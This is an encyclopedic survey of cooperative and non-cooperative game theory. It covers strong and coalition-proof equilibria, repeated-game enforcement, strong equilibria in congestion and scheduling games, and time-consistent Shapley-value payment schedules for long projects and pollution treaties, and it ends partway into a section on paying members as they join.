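# Coalition-proofness and renegotiation: which agreements last when groups can deviate and terms can be reopened

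## Agreements with and without an enforcer

Coalition-proofness and renegotiation-proofness are two tests that game theorists apply to agreements. Roughly, an agreement is coalition-proof if no group of its parties can gain by breaking it together under a new plan that the group's own members would keep. It is renegotiation-proof if the parties never reach a point where all of them would rather replace the terms. Both tests date from the late 1980s. Earlier theory mostly checked agreements against a single party acting alone, and treated the terms as fixed. But a cartel or a climate treaty can also fail because some members leave together, or because everyone agrees to drop a punishment they had all threatened.

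Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation the player might meet, and a payoff is a number that measures how well a player does when each player follows a particular strategy. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

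| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

One way to read these numbers is that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Each player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both defect and get 0, though they could each have got 2 by cooperating. They may have promised beforehand to cooperate, but they will still defect if they play only once and nobody enforces the promise.

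The concept behind that verdict comes from *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one, provided the players may randomise. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here. Most of the theory of coalitions comes from dropping the condition that the others' strategies stay fixed.

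### What repetition can enforce

Now suppose the same two players meet repeatedly and cannot foresee a last round. If they could, they would both defect in it, so they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. Payoffs in different rounds are usually compared using a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 2 in every round is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

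Suppose both players adopt the strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps to it earns 2/(1 − δ). One who defects takes 3 at once and 0 in every later round. Keeping the agreement pays if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, if δ ≥ 1/3.

When the discount factor δ is 1/2, cooperation is worth 4 and a breach is worth 3, so the agreement holds. When δ is 1/4, cooperation is worth only about 2.67, and the agreement collapses. A different threat would not help, because grim trigger already holds the offender to 0 forever, and a player can always secure at least 0 by defecting. If δ is below 1/3, no punishment can sustain cooperation in every round.

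A threat must also be one the players would carry out. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) gives a game in which the obvious threat fails this test. Rowena decides whether she and Colin get 10 each, or she gets 100 and he gets 1. At the same time, Colin decides whether to cancel the division, which leaves both with nothing. If Colin threatens to cancel forever after a single greedy division, Rowena has reason to divide evenly as long as δ is at least 0.9, since 10 a round is then worth at least the 100 she could grab. But once she has grabbed it, Colin also loses his own share in every round he cancels, so he has reason to stop.

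Reinhard Selten's refinement, subgame-perfect equilibrium, excludes such threats. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point on, and a plan is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players reach only after somebody has broken the agreement. To make Colin's threat meet this condition, Aumann has Colin punish Rowena only until her gain is gone. If he fails to punish her, she punishes him by dividing greedily. Aumann compares this to a driver who doesn't offer a policeman a bribe for fear that the policeman will report it, and a policeman who would refuse a bribe for fear that the driver would report it.

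Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is already subgame perfect, because once both players expect defection forever, defecting is each one's best reply. But it has another weakness. After a breach, both players get 0 when both could get 2, so if they can talk, they have good reason to start afresh. Theorists began studying this problem in earnest in 1989.

The general result on how much repetition can achieve is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Each player has a floor, which is the payoff they can secure even when all the others try to harm them. In the prisoner's dilemma this floor is 0. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can generate and that leave every player above their floor can result from some equilibrium of the repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in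 Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved this for subgame-perfect equilibrium with discounting. The result always holds with two players, but with three or more they needed a condition on the payoffs that allows the group to reward whoever carries out a punishment.

The folk theorem covers both fair and lopsided agreements. Suppose both players cooperate in two rounds out of three, and in the third one defects while the other cooperates. The favoured player averages 7/3 and the other averages 1. Since 1 is better than 0, the disadvantaged player will accept the arrangement if patient. Repetition can therefore support many agreements, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Stricter tests appeal partly because they might rule out many of these agreements.

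### Self-enforcing and binding agreements

An agreement that rests on grim trigger is self-enforcing because each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. In Telser's (1980) *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, each party decides alone whether to continue, with no outsider to intervene, and stops when the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of the gains from continuing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain is 1 today and the loss is 2 in every round from tomorrow, which gives the threshold of 1/3 again. Economists have applied the idea well beyond cartels. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) modelled the unwritten part of an employment relationship as a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a repeated game between firm and worker, and credited Aumann with the insight that an equilibrium can be read as a self-enforcing agreement.

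A binding agreement is one that no signatory can break alone, because a court, a mechanism or a piece of code enforces it. Nash wrote of coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire", and used this to distinguish cooperative games from his own non-cooperative ones. With an umpire, the two prisoners sign an agreement to cooperate and collect 2 each, in a single round and at any discount factor. But a court that enforces a contract when one party wants out will not normally stop both parties from cancelling it together.

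Whether an agreement is treated as binding or self-enforcing is partly a modeller's choice. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, treats agreements as binding and leaves open what enforces them. It may be the law, but it may also be social sanctions or the checks and balances of repeated play, in which case the binding agreement rests on a self-enforcing one. This shortcut is sensible for studying which agreement people will reach, but poor when the underlying punishments can themselves be renegotiated.

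### Coalitions and what they can secure

A coalition is any group of players that can coordinate its members' actions, and the grand coalition contains every player. Cooperative game theory usually starts from a characteristic function, which lists the total payoff each coalition can secure for itself. The best-known solution based on this function is the core, the set of divisions of the grand coalition's total that no smaller coalition can improve on by acting alone.

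The core can be empty even when full cooperation produces the most. A three-player example in Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* shows why. With illustrative numbers, a player alone earns 0, any two together earn 6, and all three earn 8. To keep a pair from leaving, its members' shares must add up to at least 6, so the sums for the three pairs must total at least 18. But each player belongs to two pairs, so those sums total twice 8, or 16. However the players divide the 8, two of them can do better by leaving together. If the three earned 9, the core would contain only the equal division, 3 each. If they earned 10, it would contain more than one division, including 4, 4 and 2. In games of this form, the core is nonempty only if all three together earn at least one and a half times what a pair earns.

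An enforcer does not remove this difficulty. It can hold three players to a contract they have signed, but any two of them can refuse to sign and take the 6 they can get as a pair.

In the example, a pair earns 6 whatever the third player does. Often, though, a coalition's formation or actions affect the payoffs of players outside it. These effects, called externalities, make the characteristic function hard even to write down. Ray's book gives the example of three identical firms that sell the same product and may form a cartel. Profits are scaled so that a cartel of all three earns 36. If two firms form a cartel and the third stays out, the cartel and the third firm each earn 16. If all three compete, each earns 9.

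John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory in 1944, counted only what a coalition could guarantee itself against the worst that outsiders might do. If a single firm left the cartel, the other two could flood the market and drive the price down to cost. The firm can therefore guarantee itself only 0 by leaving, so it should accept any share of the cartel's profit, however small. Ray calls this "clearly absurd", since the other two would ruin themselves by flooding the market.

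A more optimistic member might expect the other two to stay together, in which case it would earn 16 by leaving instead of its equal share of 12. But the remaining two would earn only 8 each, and either could get 9 by leaving. The pair therefore breaks up, and the first deserter ends with 9, less than if it had stayed. The cartel survives because its members anticipate the second departure, and a list of guaranteed payoffs would not show this.

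### Where the theories differ

Theories of lasting agreements part ways over who may deviate, when the terms may be reopened, and what can be enforced.

Nash equilibrium rules out profitable deviations by only one player at a time. Fudenberg and Maskin use this in their proof of the basic folk theorem, where if several players break the agreement at once, the rest may ignore it. The definition allows this, but it is a large omission if the players can talk to one another. Since 1959, theorists have also studied strong equilibrium, in which no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. But some groups that would gain by deviating could not hold together afterwards. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who are both defecting would gain by switching to cooperation together, but each would then want to betray the other. Whether their joint plan counts as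 a real threat to the original one depends on the definition used.

Renegotiation can save an agreement as well as destroy it. In another of Ray's examples, three players contribute to a public good such as pollution control. If all three act together, each gets about 3.46. If one leaves permanently, the other two still prefer to stay together (2.89 each, against 2.67 if they split as well), and the leaver, who benefits from their efforts, gets 3.50. So one player leaves, and the total falls from 10.39 to 9.27. But if the leaver can return, the two who stayed can offer more than 3.50 to bring the leaver back and still be better off themselves. They might also break up to push the leaver into returning on more equal terms. Ray sees no single right assumption about whether exit is final, because that depends on the "technology of commitment". For example, a dirty factory may be too costly to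 replace, while a filter can be added to an old plant at moderate expense. Models also differ on whose consent a change requires, and giving every signatory a veto leads to different results from letting a majority decide.

At one extreme, nothing enforces the agreement, so it must be an equilibrium of some kind. Much work on coalitions takes an intermediate position, in which members can bind themselves to one another but not to outsiders. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, use the example of a cartel to distinguish whether a member would cheat on the agreed price once the cartel exists from whether a firm would join at all, when it might do better by staying out while the rest combine. They assume the first problem away and study the second. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that with full information and binding contracts, the parties will always bargain their way to an efficient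 outcome, meaning that no other outcome would make them all better off. Ray replies that the contract may be binding but the negotiation before it is not, and a player who expects to profit from other people's agreement has a reason to stay out of it.

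## 1959 onward: agreements that no group can profitably break

Two players can sometimes break a Nash equilibrium that neither could profitably break alone. In an example from *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023), three or more players each choose 0 or 1. If at most one player chooses 1, everyone gets 0. If two or more choose 1, those who chose 1 get 1 each and the rest get −1. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 0. But if two players switch together, they get 1 each.

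Aumann extended Nash's test from single players to groups in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*, which appeared in 1959. A plan x is a strong equilibrium if no coalition B has a joint strategy y_B such that

uᵢ(y_B, x_−B) > uᵢ(x) for every player i in B.

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, and x_−B is what the players outside B do under the original plan. In words, no group can change its members' strategies so that all of them gain while everyone else keeps to the plan. Members cannot compensate one another, so a deviation that gives one of them 10 more and another 1 less does not count.

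A coalition may consist of one player, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. It may also include everyone, so no outcome is better for every player than a strong equilibrium. In the example, everyone choosing 1 is a strong equilibrium, since no outcome gives any player a payoff above 1.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. A player who cooperates, even with a small probability, can gain by defecting instead. That leaves mutual defection, which pays 0 each, and from there the two can switch together to cooperation and get 2 each. (Work from 2006 onward showed that a mediator authorised to act for the players can create strong equilibria in some games that lack them.)

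### Strong equilibria in repeated play

Aumann was mainly interested in games that the same players repeat forever. He measured success by the long-run average payoff, without discounting, so no finite number of rounds affects the result. The central theorem of the 1959 paper, which Aumann restated in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960), is that the strong equilibria of the repeated game produce exactly the payoffs in what theorists now call the beta-core of the one-shot game.

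A payoff that the players can jointly achieve is in the beta-core if, for every coalition, the outsiders have a joint strategy that stops its members from all doing better, however the coalition replies. The grand coalition has no outsiders, so for it the condition is that no outcome is better for everyone. For the alpha-core, the coalition moves first and can block a payoff only if it has one strategy that makes all its members better off whatever the outsiders do. Blocking is harder under this rule, so the alpha-core is at least as large as the beta-core.

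The beta version fits repeated play because deviators know the plan they are deviating from. If the agreed payoff is in the beta-core and a coalition departs from the plan, the outsiders switch permanently to a strategy against which the coalition cannot make every member better off. The coalition may gain for a few rounds, but those gains do not affect the long-run average, so at least one member ends up no better off. If the agreed payoff is outside the beta-core, some coalition has a profitable reply to anything the outsiders might do. It knows their plan, including the punishments, so it can choose such a reply in every round.

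In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can hold the other to 0 by defecting. The beta-core therefore contains the average payoffs that give both players at least 0 and cannot be raised for both at once. Mutual cooperation qualifies, as does the lopsided agreement that averages 7/3 for one player and 1 for the other, but perpetual defection does not. The group test thus excludes wasteful agreements that the folk theorem allows, but still permits many unfair ones.

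One of Aumann's examples shows how taking turns can replace a coin toss. The first player can end the round, taking 2 and leaving 1 for the second player, or can let the second player award 6 to either of them. In a single round the second player would keep the 6, so the first ends the round. If they play forever, they can alternate who gets the 6 and average 3 each per round. If the second player ever keeps the 6 out of turn, the first can end every later round at once, leaving the second with 1 per round.

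Some games have an empty beta-core, so they have no strong equilibrium even when repeated endlessly. The definition of strong equilibrium also doesn't require punishments to be credible. The outsiders may have to hurt themselves forever to punish a deviating group, as Colin would by cancelling every division.

### Where strong equilibria exist

Strong equilibria are rare in one-shot games, but congestion games often have them. In a congestion game, players choose among resources such as roads, and the cost of each resource to a user depends on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that these games always have a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Some have no strong equilibrium. In an example from Holzman and Monderer's *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games* (2014), two drivers choose between two roads. Road A has a cost of 0 for a driver alone on it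 and 2 each if both use it. Road B has a cost of 3 for a driver alone on it and 1 each if both use it. Each driver has a lower cost on A whatever the other does, so both take A, at a cost of 2 each. Both would have had a cost of only 1 on B, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

The trouble here comes from combining a road that gets worse with use and one that gets better. Suppose instead that more users never raise the payoff from a resource, and that each player uses only one resource. Then every Nash equilibrium is strong, a result that Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games*, credit to Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone. Suppose some players switch together. If a resource ends up with more users than before, a player who moved there gets no more than they would have by moving alone, which was already not worth doing. If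 no resource gains users, every resource has the same number of users as before, so the deviators' total payoff is unchanged and they cannot all be better off.

When users share a fixed cost, by contrast, each additional user lowers what the others pay. Suppose two players share a facility that costs 2, paying 1 each. Neither gains by moving alone to a facility that costs 1, but if they move together they pay 0.5 each. Their original arrangement is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one. Still, if each player uses one facility, a strong equilibrium always exists, and Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz give a procedure for finding it. The procedure calculates how well each facility would serve its users if everyone able to use it did so, then assigns everyone who can use the best facility to it. These players can do no better elsewhere, so they will never join a deviation. The procedure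 then repeats with the remaining players.

When routes consist of several roads, guaranteeing a strong equilibrium requires further conditions. Holzman and Monderer show that when costs rise with traffic, a strong equilibrium always exists on networks built only by placing smaller networks side by side or attaching a single road to one end. On any other network, some rising costs rule one out. When costs fall with traffic and everyone makes the same trip, every network has a strong equilibrium, since everyone can take the route that is lowest-cost when all of them share it.

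Whether a strong equilibrium exists also depends on how a player's costs combine. *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2009) shows that one always exists when players care only about the most expensive resource they use, as when the slowest link limits a connection. A group deviation can raise an outsider's cost only if a deviator joins a resource that the outsider uses. That deviator now pays at least as much as the outsider, and paid even more before. So if all the players' costs are listed from highest to lowest, every profitable group deviation lowers the first entry that changes. A finite game has finitely many such lists, so the deviations must eventually stop.

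Rabia Nessah and Guoqiang Tian gave sufficient conditions for such agreements to exist in games with continuous choices, such as how much to produce. Each player's options must form a closed, bounded set without gaps, and payoffs must be continuous and concave, which roughly means that extra effort brings diminishing returns. A more demanding condition, "coalition consistency", requires that weights can be assigned to each coalition's members so that, from any starting plan, a single new plan contains every coalition's best reply. A coalition's best reply is the one that gives its members the highest weighted total payoff. A prisoner's dilemma with continuous contributions fails this condition because each player's best reply alone is to give nothing, while the pair's best reply has at least one player giving the maximum.

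### What group stability does for welfare

Where strong equilibria exist, they can rule out very bad outcomes. Computer scientists measure this with the strong price of anarchy, which is the cost of the worst strong equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost (Andelman, Feldman and Mansour, *Strong price of anarchy*, 2009). The ordinary price of anarchy uses the worst Nash equilibrium instead.

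Suppose two jobs are suited to different machines. Each takes 1 minute on the right machine and 100 minutes on the wrong one, and each job's owner waits until the machine used has finished all its jobs. If both jobs are on the wrong machines, each owner waits 100 minutes. An owner who switches alone waits 101 minutes, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although the wait is 100 times as long as in the best arrangement. Making the jobs slower on the wrong machines can raise this ratio without limit. But both owners would gain by swapping machines, so the arrangement is not a strong equilibrium. Andelman and colleagues prove that, with m machines, strong equilibria always exist and their worst-case ratio to the optimum is between m and 2m − 1.

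*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2018) studies a broad class of games in which an extra participant never lowers total welfare and each player receives at least what their participation adds to it. In these games, a strong equilibrium always achieves at least half of the highest possible total welfare, while the worst Nash equilibrium with n players can achieve only 1/n of it.

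The proof starts from a strong equilibrium and supposes that all players switch to their strategies in the best outcome. At least one player would not gain, so that player keeps the original strategy and only the others switch. At least one of them would not gain either, and the step repeats until no players are left. Each player therefore earns at least as much in the equilibrium as in the switch they blocked, and so at least what they would have added to total welfare there. Summed over all players, these contributions are at least the best total minus the equilibrium total. The equilibrium total is therefore at least that difference, which makes it at least half of the best total.

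These guarantees do not apply to games without a strong equilibrium, and allowing coalitions to randomise can eliminate strong equilibria that would otherwise exist. In the scheduling game with at least five identical machines and more than three times as many identical jobs, Andelman and colleagues find no strong equilibrium when both players and coalitions may randomise.

### Limits on the size of coalitions

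Large groups are hard to organise, so one remedy is to consider only deviations by small groups. A k-strong equilibrium is a plan from which no coalition of at most k players can deviate so that all its members gain. With k = 1 this is Nash equilibrium, and with k equal to the number of players it is strong equilibrium. The choice of k can decide whether any stable plan exists. In a game where players pay to build links in a network, Andelman and colleagues find link prices at which six or more players have no stable network if three can deviate together, but always have one if only pairs can. In *Coalitional Nash Equilibria*, Laraki (2014) instead lets the modeller list the coalitions that may deviate.

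Computer scientists often use the term k-resilient equilibrium, which comes from 2006 work by Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern, but they use it in two ways. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* uses it to mean that no coalition of up to k players can make all its members better off, as in k-strong equilibrium. "Strongly" k-resilient equilibrium requires that no member of such a coalition can gain, even at the other members' expense. Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, call this stricter condition t-resilience. The stricter condition makes sense where one person may control several online accounts and would accept losses on some of them to benefit another.

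### Minimising the gain from deviating

Even finding out whether a strong equilibrium exists can be impractical. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2008 that the problem is NP-complete for symmetric two-player games, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, by Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (April 2026), proposes looking instead for the plan that groups have the least incentive to break. A minimum average-strong equilibrium (MASE) is a plan that minimizes the largest average gain per member that any coalition could get by deviating. At least one always exists. The plan may use a shared random device to coordinate the players' actions.

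In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose each player cooperates with probability q. A player who defects for certain gains q. If both switch to certain cooperation, they gain 2 − 2q each. The larger of these gains is smallest at q = 2/3, where both equal 2/3. Under mutual cooperation, a lone defector gains 1, and under mutual defection, the pair can gain 2 each by switching to cooperation. The plan with q = 2/3 is not self-enforcing, since each player would still rather defect. A fine of 2/3 per deviating player is the smallest that would make some plan safe from every coalition, even if its members could share their gains.

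To compute such a plan, Liu and colleagues set up a contest between a "correlator", who picks joint actions for the players, and a "deviator", who picks a coalition and its deviation. In each round, each chooses what would have worked best against the other's past choices, with some random noise added. The average of the correlator's choices approaches a MASE, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

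The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, so the algorithm does not list them all. It divides the players into small overlapping groups according to who affects whose payoffs, solves each group's problem and makes the solutions agree where the groups overlap. The running time is exponential only in the treewidth, which measures how far the network of these connections is from a tree. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can substantially reduce this dependence. The running time also grows with the number of permitted coalitions, so the method suits large games only if few coalitions are permitted, for example only pairs.

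Approximating a MASE is NP-hard in general, even when only single players may deviate. The version closest to Aumann's idea, based on the gain of the coalition member who gains least, is harder still, because it is NP-hard to approximate even in games small enough for a computer to list every joint action. Averaging the members' gains makes the problem more manageable, but a coalition can then count as a threat even if one of its members would lose.

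Liu and colleagues also order the related concepts by the deviations that defeat a plan. A plan that satisfies any concept in the table also satisfies those below it.

| Test | A plan fails if some coalition has a deviation that … |
|---|---|
| Sum-strong | raises its members' total payoff |
| Strictly strong | harms no member and benefits at least one |
| Strong | benefits every member |
| Coalition-proof | benefits every member and is itself self-enforcing |

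Some three-player games provably have no plan that passes even the coalition-proof test, with or without a shared random device. In experiments on random games, standard learning algorithms settled on plans that pairs of players could increasingly exploit as the number of players grew.

### Deviations that would not last

*Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) reports that critics find strong equilibrium too demanding because it allows players unlimited private communication. Any group can plan a joint deviation, and the definition does not require that its members would stick to the plan. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two defectors could agree to switch to cooperation, but they would need an enforcer to make the switch last, and with an enforcer they could have agreed to cooperate from the start.

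The objection has less force in repeated games. Two players who expect to defect forever could agree on grim trigger instead, and if their discount factor is at least 1/3, neither would gain by defecting. So there is good reason to reject perpetual defection in the repeated game but accept mutual defection in a single round. Strong equilibrium rules out both. From 1987 onward, theorists tried to draw this distinction with coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, which only has to withstand deviations that would themselves survive further deviations.

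## 1977 onward: payment schedules that keep partners in a long project

In a long project, what each partner could earn by leaving changes as the work goes on. One may learn skills that others will pay for, while another spends money on equipment that is useless elsewhere. A partner can then have a reason to leave halfway, even if everyone accepted the division of the gains at the start and everything has gone to plan. Leon Petrosyan, a mathematician in Leningrad, described this problem in 1977. He and N. N. Danilov soon proposed a solution: keep each partner's total the same, but change when the money is paid.

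Earlier work had mostly avoided the problem by assuming that the partners sign binding agreements. The tutorial *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2007) objects that so many spouses, business partners and countries end up in court that such agreements do not seem to bind very well.

Suppose two partners, player 1 and player 2, have a project that brings in 4 at its first stage and 8 at its second. At the start, either could earn 4 by going alone. By the second stage, player 1 could earn 5 alone and player 2 only 1. If they split the income equally as it arrives, each gets 2 and then 4, for a total of 6, which is more than the 4 either could have earned alone. But when the second stage begins, player 1 has only 4 to come and can leave for 5. Player 2 then ends up with 2 + 1 = 3, less than the 4 from going alone at the start, and so wouldn't join if they foresaw this.

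### From a fair total to a schedule

An imputation is a division of the grand coalition's total that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. At the start of the project, any division of the 12 that gives both players at least 4 qualifies. To choose one, Petrosyan's followers often use the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Imagine that the players join in random order and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the total. The Shapley value is each player's average over all the possible orders. For n players and a characteristic function v, player i receives

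φᵢ = Σ [k!(n − k − 1)!/n!] × [v(K with i) − v(K)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions K that do not include i, and k is the number of players in K.

At the start of the project, whoever joins first adds 4 and whoever joins second adds 8, so each player's average is 6. At the second stage, player 1 adds 5 by joining first and 7 by joining second, for an average of 6, while player 2 adds 1 by joining first and 3 by joining second, for an average of 2. The first-stage payment has to make up the difference between each player's two averages, which is 0 for player 1 and 4 for player 2.

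| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley share of the whole project | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley share of what remains at stage two | 6 | 2 |
| Payment at stage one | 0 | 4 |
| Payment at stage two | 6 | 2 |

Player 1 receives nothing in the first stage, but would get only 4 by leaving at the start and only 5 by leaving at the second stage. Player 2 receives payment early because their bargaining position is about to weaken sharply. The allocation is time-consistent because the payments remaining at each stage equal what the agreed rule would give if the partners applied it afresh. The payment schedule that produces this allocation is called an imputation distribution procedure.

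Most of this literature uses differential games, in which time runs continuously. The players' actions u₁, …, uₙ change a state x, such as a stock of fish or of pollution, according to dx/dt = f(x, u₁, …, uₙ). Each player's payoff is their income added up over time. The cooperative trajectory is the path that the state follows when the players maximise the sum of their payoffs. At every point on this path, the rest of the project is itself a game.

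Let ξᵢ(t) be player i's share of what remains at time t, under the agreed rule, and let βᵢ(t) be the rate at which player i receives money. Time consistency requires, at every t, that

ξᵢ(0) = ∫₀ᵗ βᵢ(s) ds + ξᵢ(t).

In words, what player i has received so far plus what the rule still gives must equal the original share. The left side does not change with t, so the right side cannot either, and differentiating gives

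βᵢ(t) = −dξᵢ(t)/dt.

Each player is therefore owed money exactly as fast as their remaining claim shrinks. If the players discount the future at a rate ρ, the condition becomes

ξᵢ(0) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ρs) βᵢ(s) ds + e^(−ρt) ξᵢ(t),

and differentiating and multiplying by e^(ρt) gives

βᵢ(t) = ρξᵢ(t) − dξᵢ(t)/dt.

The extra term is interest on the outstanding part of the claim. In both versions the payments to the players add up to the project's current income, so the schedule never needs outside money.

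An individual payment can still be negative. *Time-consistency* (Petrosyan, 2015) gives an example in which four players move in turn, and each can stop and take 5 or let the game continue. If nobody stops, each gets 3 at the end. The first player would stop at once, although the four could earn 12 together by continuing. The Shapley value at the start gives the first player 6.75 and the others 1.75 each. No income arrives before the end, so the other three have to use their own money to pay the first player to continue. Later players also receive payments when their turns come.

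### Sharing the cost of cutting pollution

The best-known application is to pollution that crosses borders. In *Time-Consistent Shapley Value Allocation of Pollution Cost Reduction* (1999, published in a journal in 2003), Petrosyan and Georges Zaccour calculated what every possible coalition of countries could achieve, used the Shapley value to divide the total cost of reducing pollution among the countries, and spread each country's share over time with the discounted formula.

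Benchekroun and Taherkhani (2013), in *Adaptation and the Allocation of Pollution Reduction Costs*, give a simple version. The stock of pollution S grows with the countries' emissions and decays naturally at a rate a:

dS/dt = e₁ + … + eₙ − aS.

Country i suffers damage πᵢS, and cutting emissions by c costs it γc²/2. Because pollution decays and countries discount the future, the lifetime damage that one more tonne does to country i is πᵢ/(ρ + a). A country acting alone cuts until its last tonne costs as much to avoid as the harm that tonne would do at home. Under a treaty, every country counts the harm to all of them:

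cut alone = πᵢ/[γ(ρ + a)], cut under the treaty = (π₁ + … + πₙ)/[γ(ρ + a)].

Suppose γ is 1 and a tonne does lifetime damage of 3 to country A and 1 to country B. Acting alone, A cuts 3 tonnes a year at a cost of 4.5, and B cuts 1 tonne at a cost of 0.5. Under a treaty, each cuts 4 tonnes at a cost of 8. The treaty avoids 4 more tonnes a year, which is worth 4 to B, but B's costs rise by 7.5, so B will refuse unless A helps to pay. Together the two gain 5 a year, and the Shapley value gives each half of that. A therefore pays B 6 a year, so that A bears 14 of the 16 in yearly costs and B bears 2.

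The transfer is constant in this version because the pollution stock affects each country's remaining costs only through the damage that country suffers. Under the payment formula, each country bears that damage as it happens and pays a fixed amount towards the cuts. If damage rose more than proportionally with the stock, the gain from cooperating would depend on how polluted the world already was, and the transfer would have to change over time.

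Tying payments to outside options can make one country worse off when another protects itself. Suppose A builds sea walls, which reduce its damage from 3 per tonne to 2. The treaty now requires cuts of only 3 tonnes each, and A has less reason to pay for B's cuts. B's yearly gain, compared with a world in which nobody cuts anything, falls from 6 to 3.75. Benchekroun and Taherkhani prove that in their model, whenever one country becomes less vulnerable, its own costs fall and every other country's costs rise, although the total falls. Even when all countries' damage falls by the same amount, some can end up worse off, so they have no reason to support the improvement.

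### Switching to another division midway

The Shapley value gives a single division, but other rules, such as the core, allow many. Partners who agreed only that the division should be in the core might switch from one core division to another halfway through. *Strongly time-consistent solutions in cooperative dynamic games* studies when the whole plan remains acceptable after such a switch. A rule is strongly time-consistent if payments can be scheduled so that the money already paid, plus *any* division the rule allows for the remainder, adds up to a division the rule allowed at the start.

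In the two-stage project, the core at the start contains every division of 12 that gives each player at least 4. At stage two, it contains every division of 8 that gives player 1 at least 5 and player 2 at least 1. Suppose the partners plan to pay each player 2 at stage one, then 6 to player 1 and 2 to player 2 at stage two. The totals of 8 and 4 are in the core at the start, and the stage-two payments are in the core at stage two. But if the partners switch at stage two to 7 and 1, which is also in that core, the totals become 9 and 3, and player 2 would have done better alone. The Shapley schedule avoids this by paying 0 to player 1 and 4 to player 2 at stage one, so that every core division at stage two leaves both players with totals between 5 and 7.

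The core rarely has this property. One remedy is to split each moment's income in the same proportions as some core division of everything still to come. Any later switch then stays within the new rule, but the rule may pay a player too little. In the example, player 2 could get as little as 1.33 at stage one and 1 at stage two. Neither player would want to leave at stage two, but player 2 would have done better not to join.

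### What a departing coalition can earn

All these schedules rely on an estimate of what a player or coalition would get by leaving, which depends on how the others would react. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's worst-case assumption makes almost any treaty look stable. Petrosyan and Zaccour assumed instead that the outsiders would do what they would have done without any treaty. This makes the simple pollution game convex, meaning that a newcomer adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Shapley proved in 1971 that in convex games the Shapley value is in the core. The rest of the pollution game has the same form at any date as the whole game, so under this assumption no group of countries can ever gain by leaving together.

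The conclusion can fail if the others would keep cooperating. The table gives an example with four identical countries, where γ is 1 and a tonne of emissions does lifetime damage of 1 to each country. It shows one country's yearly gain relative to a world in which nobody cuts emissions.

| | Tonnes avoided | Own cost | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cooperate | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| One leaves and the treaty collapses | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
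| One leaves and the other three continue | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

If a departure ends the treaty, equal shares are enough to keep everyone in. If the other three would carry on, each country needs at least 9.5 to stay, which comes to 38, and the treaty produces only 32. No payment schedule can close that gap. (Research on climate treaties from 1994 onward has studied what the remaining members would actually do.)

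Wu, Tur and Ye (2025) adopt the more demanding assumption in *Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players*. Their model has two farsighted players who suffer from pollution and a myopic one who does not. The environment cleans itself faster in one season than in the other. Outside an agreement, the myopic player produces at full capacity, so the farsighted players must compensate it for the income it loses by producing less. At every date, each player must receive at least what they would earn by leaving while the other two stayed together. A suitable division exists only if the joint payoff still to come is never less than the sum of those three amounts. Wu and colleagues turn this into a condition on the model's parameters and then apply the usual discounted formula. Their requirement covers departures by a single player, but not by two players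 together.

Parilina and Zaccour (2021), in *Payment schemes for sustaining cooperation in dynamic games*, point out that each assumption about outsiders yields a different division, so the partners would have to negotiate over the assumption as well. The method also requires a lot of computation. With five players and ten stages, it needs 310 coalition values, and each may require solving a difficult game.

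### Paying members as they join

The story of players arriving in random order can also be used as an actual payment rule, with each newcomer paid whatever their arrival adds. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, examines whether players would go along with this rule. In the model, one randomly chosen outsider at a time is offered entry and can either accept or let somebody else go first.

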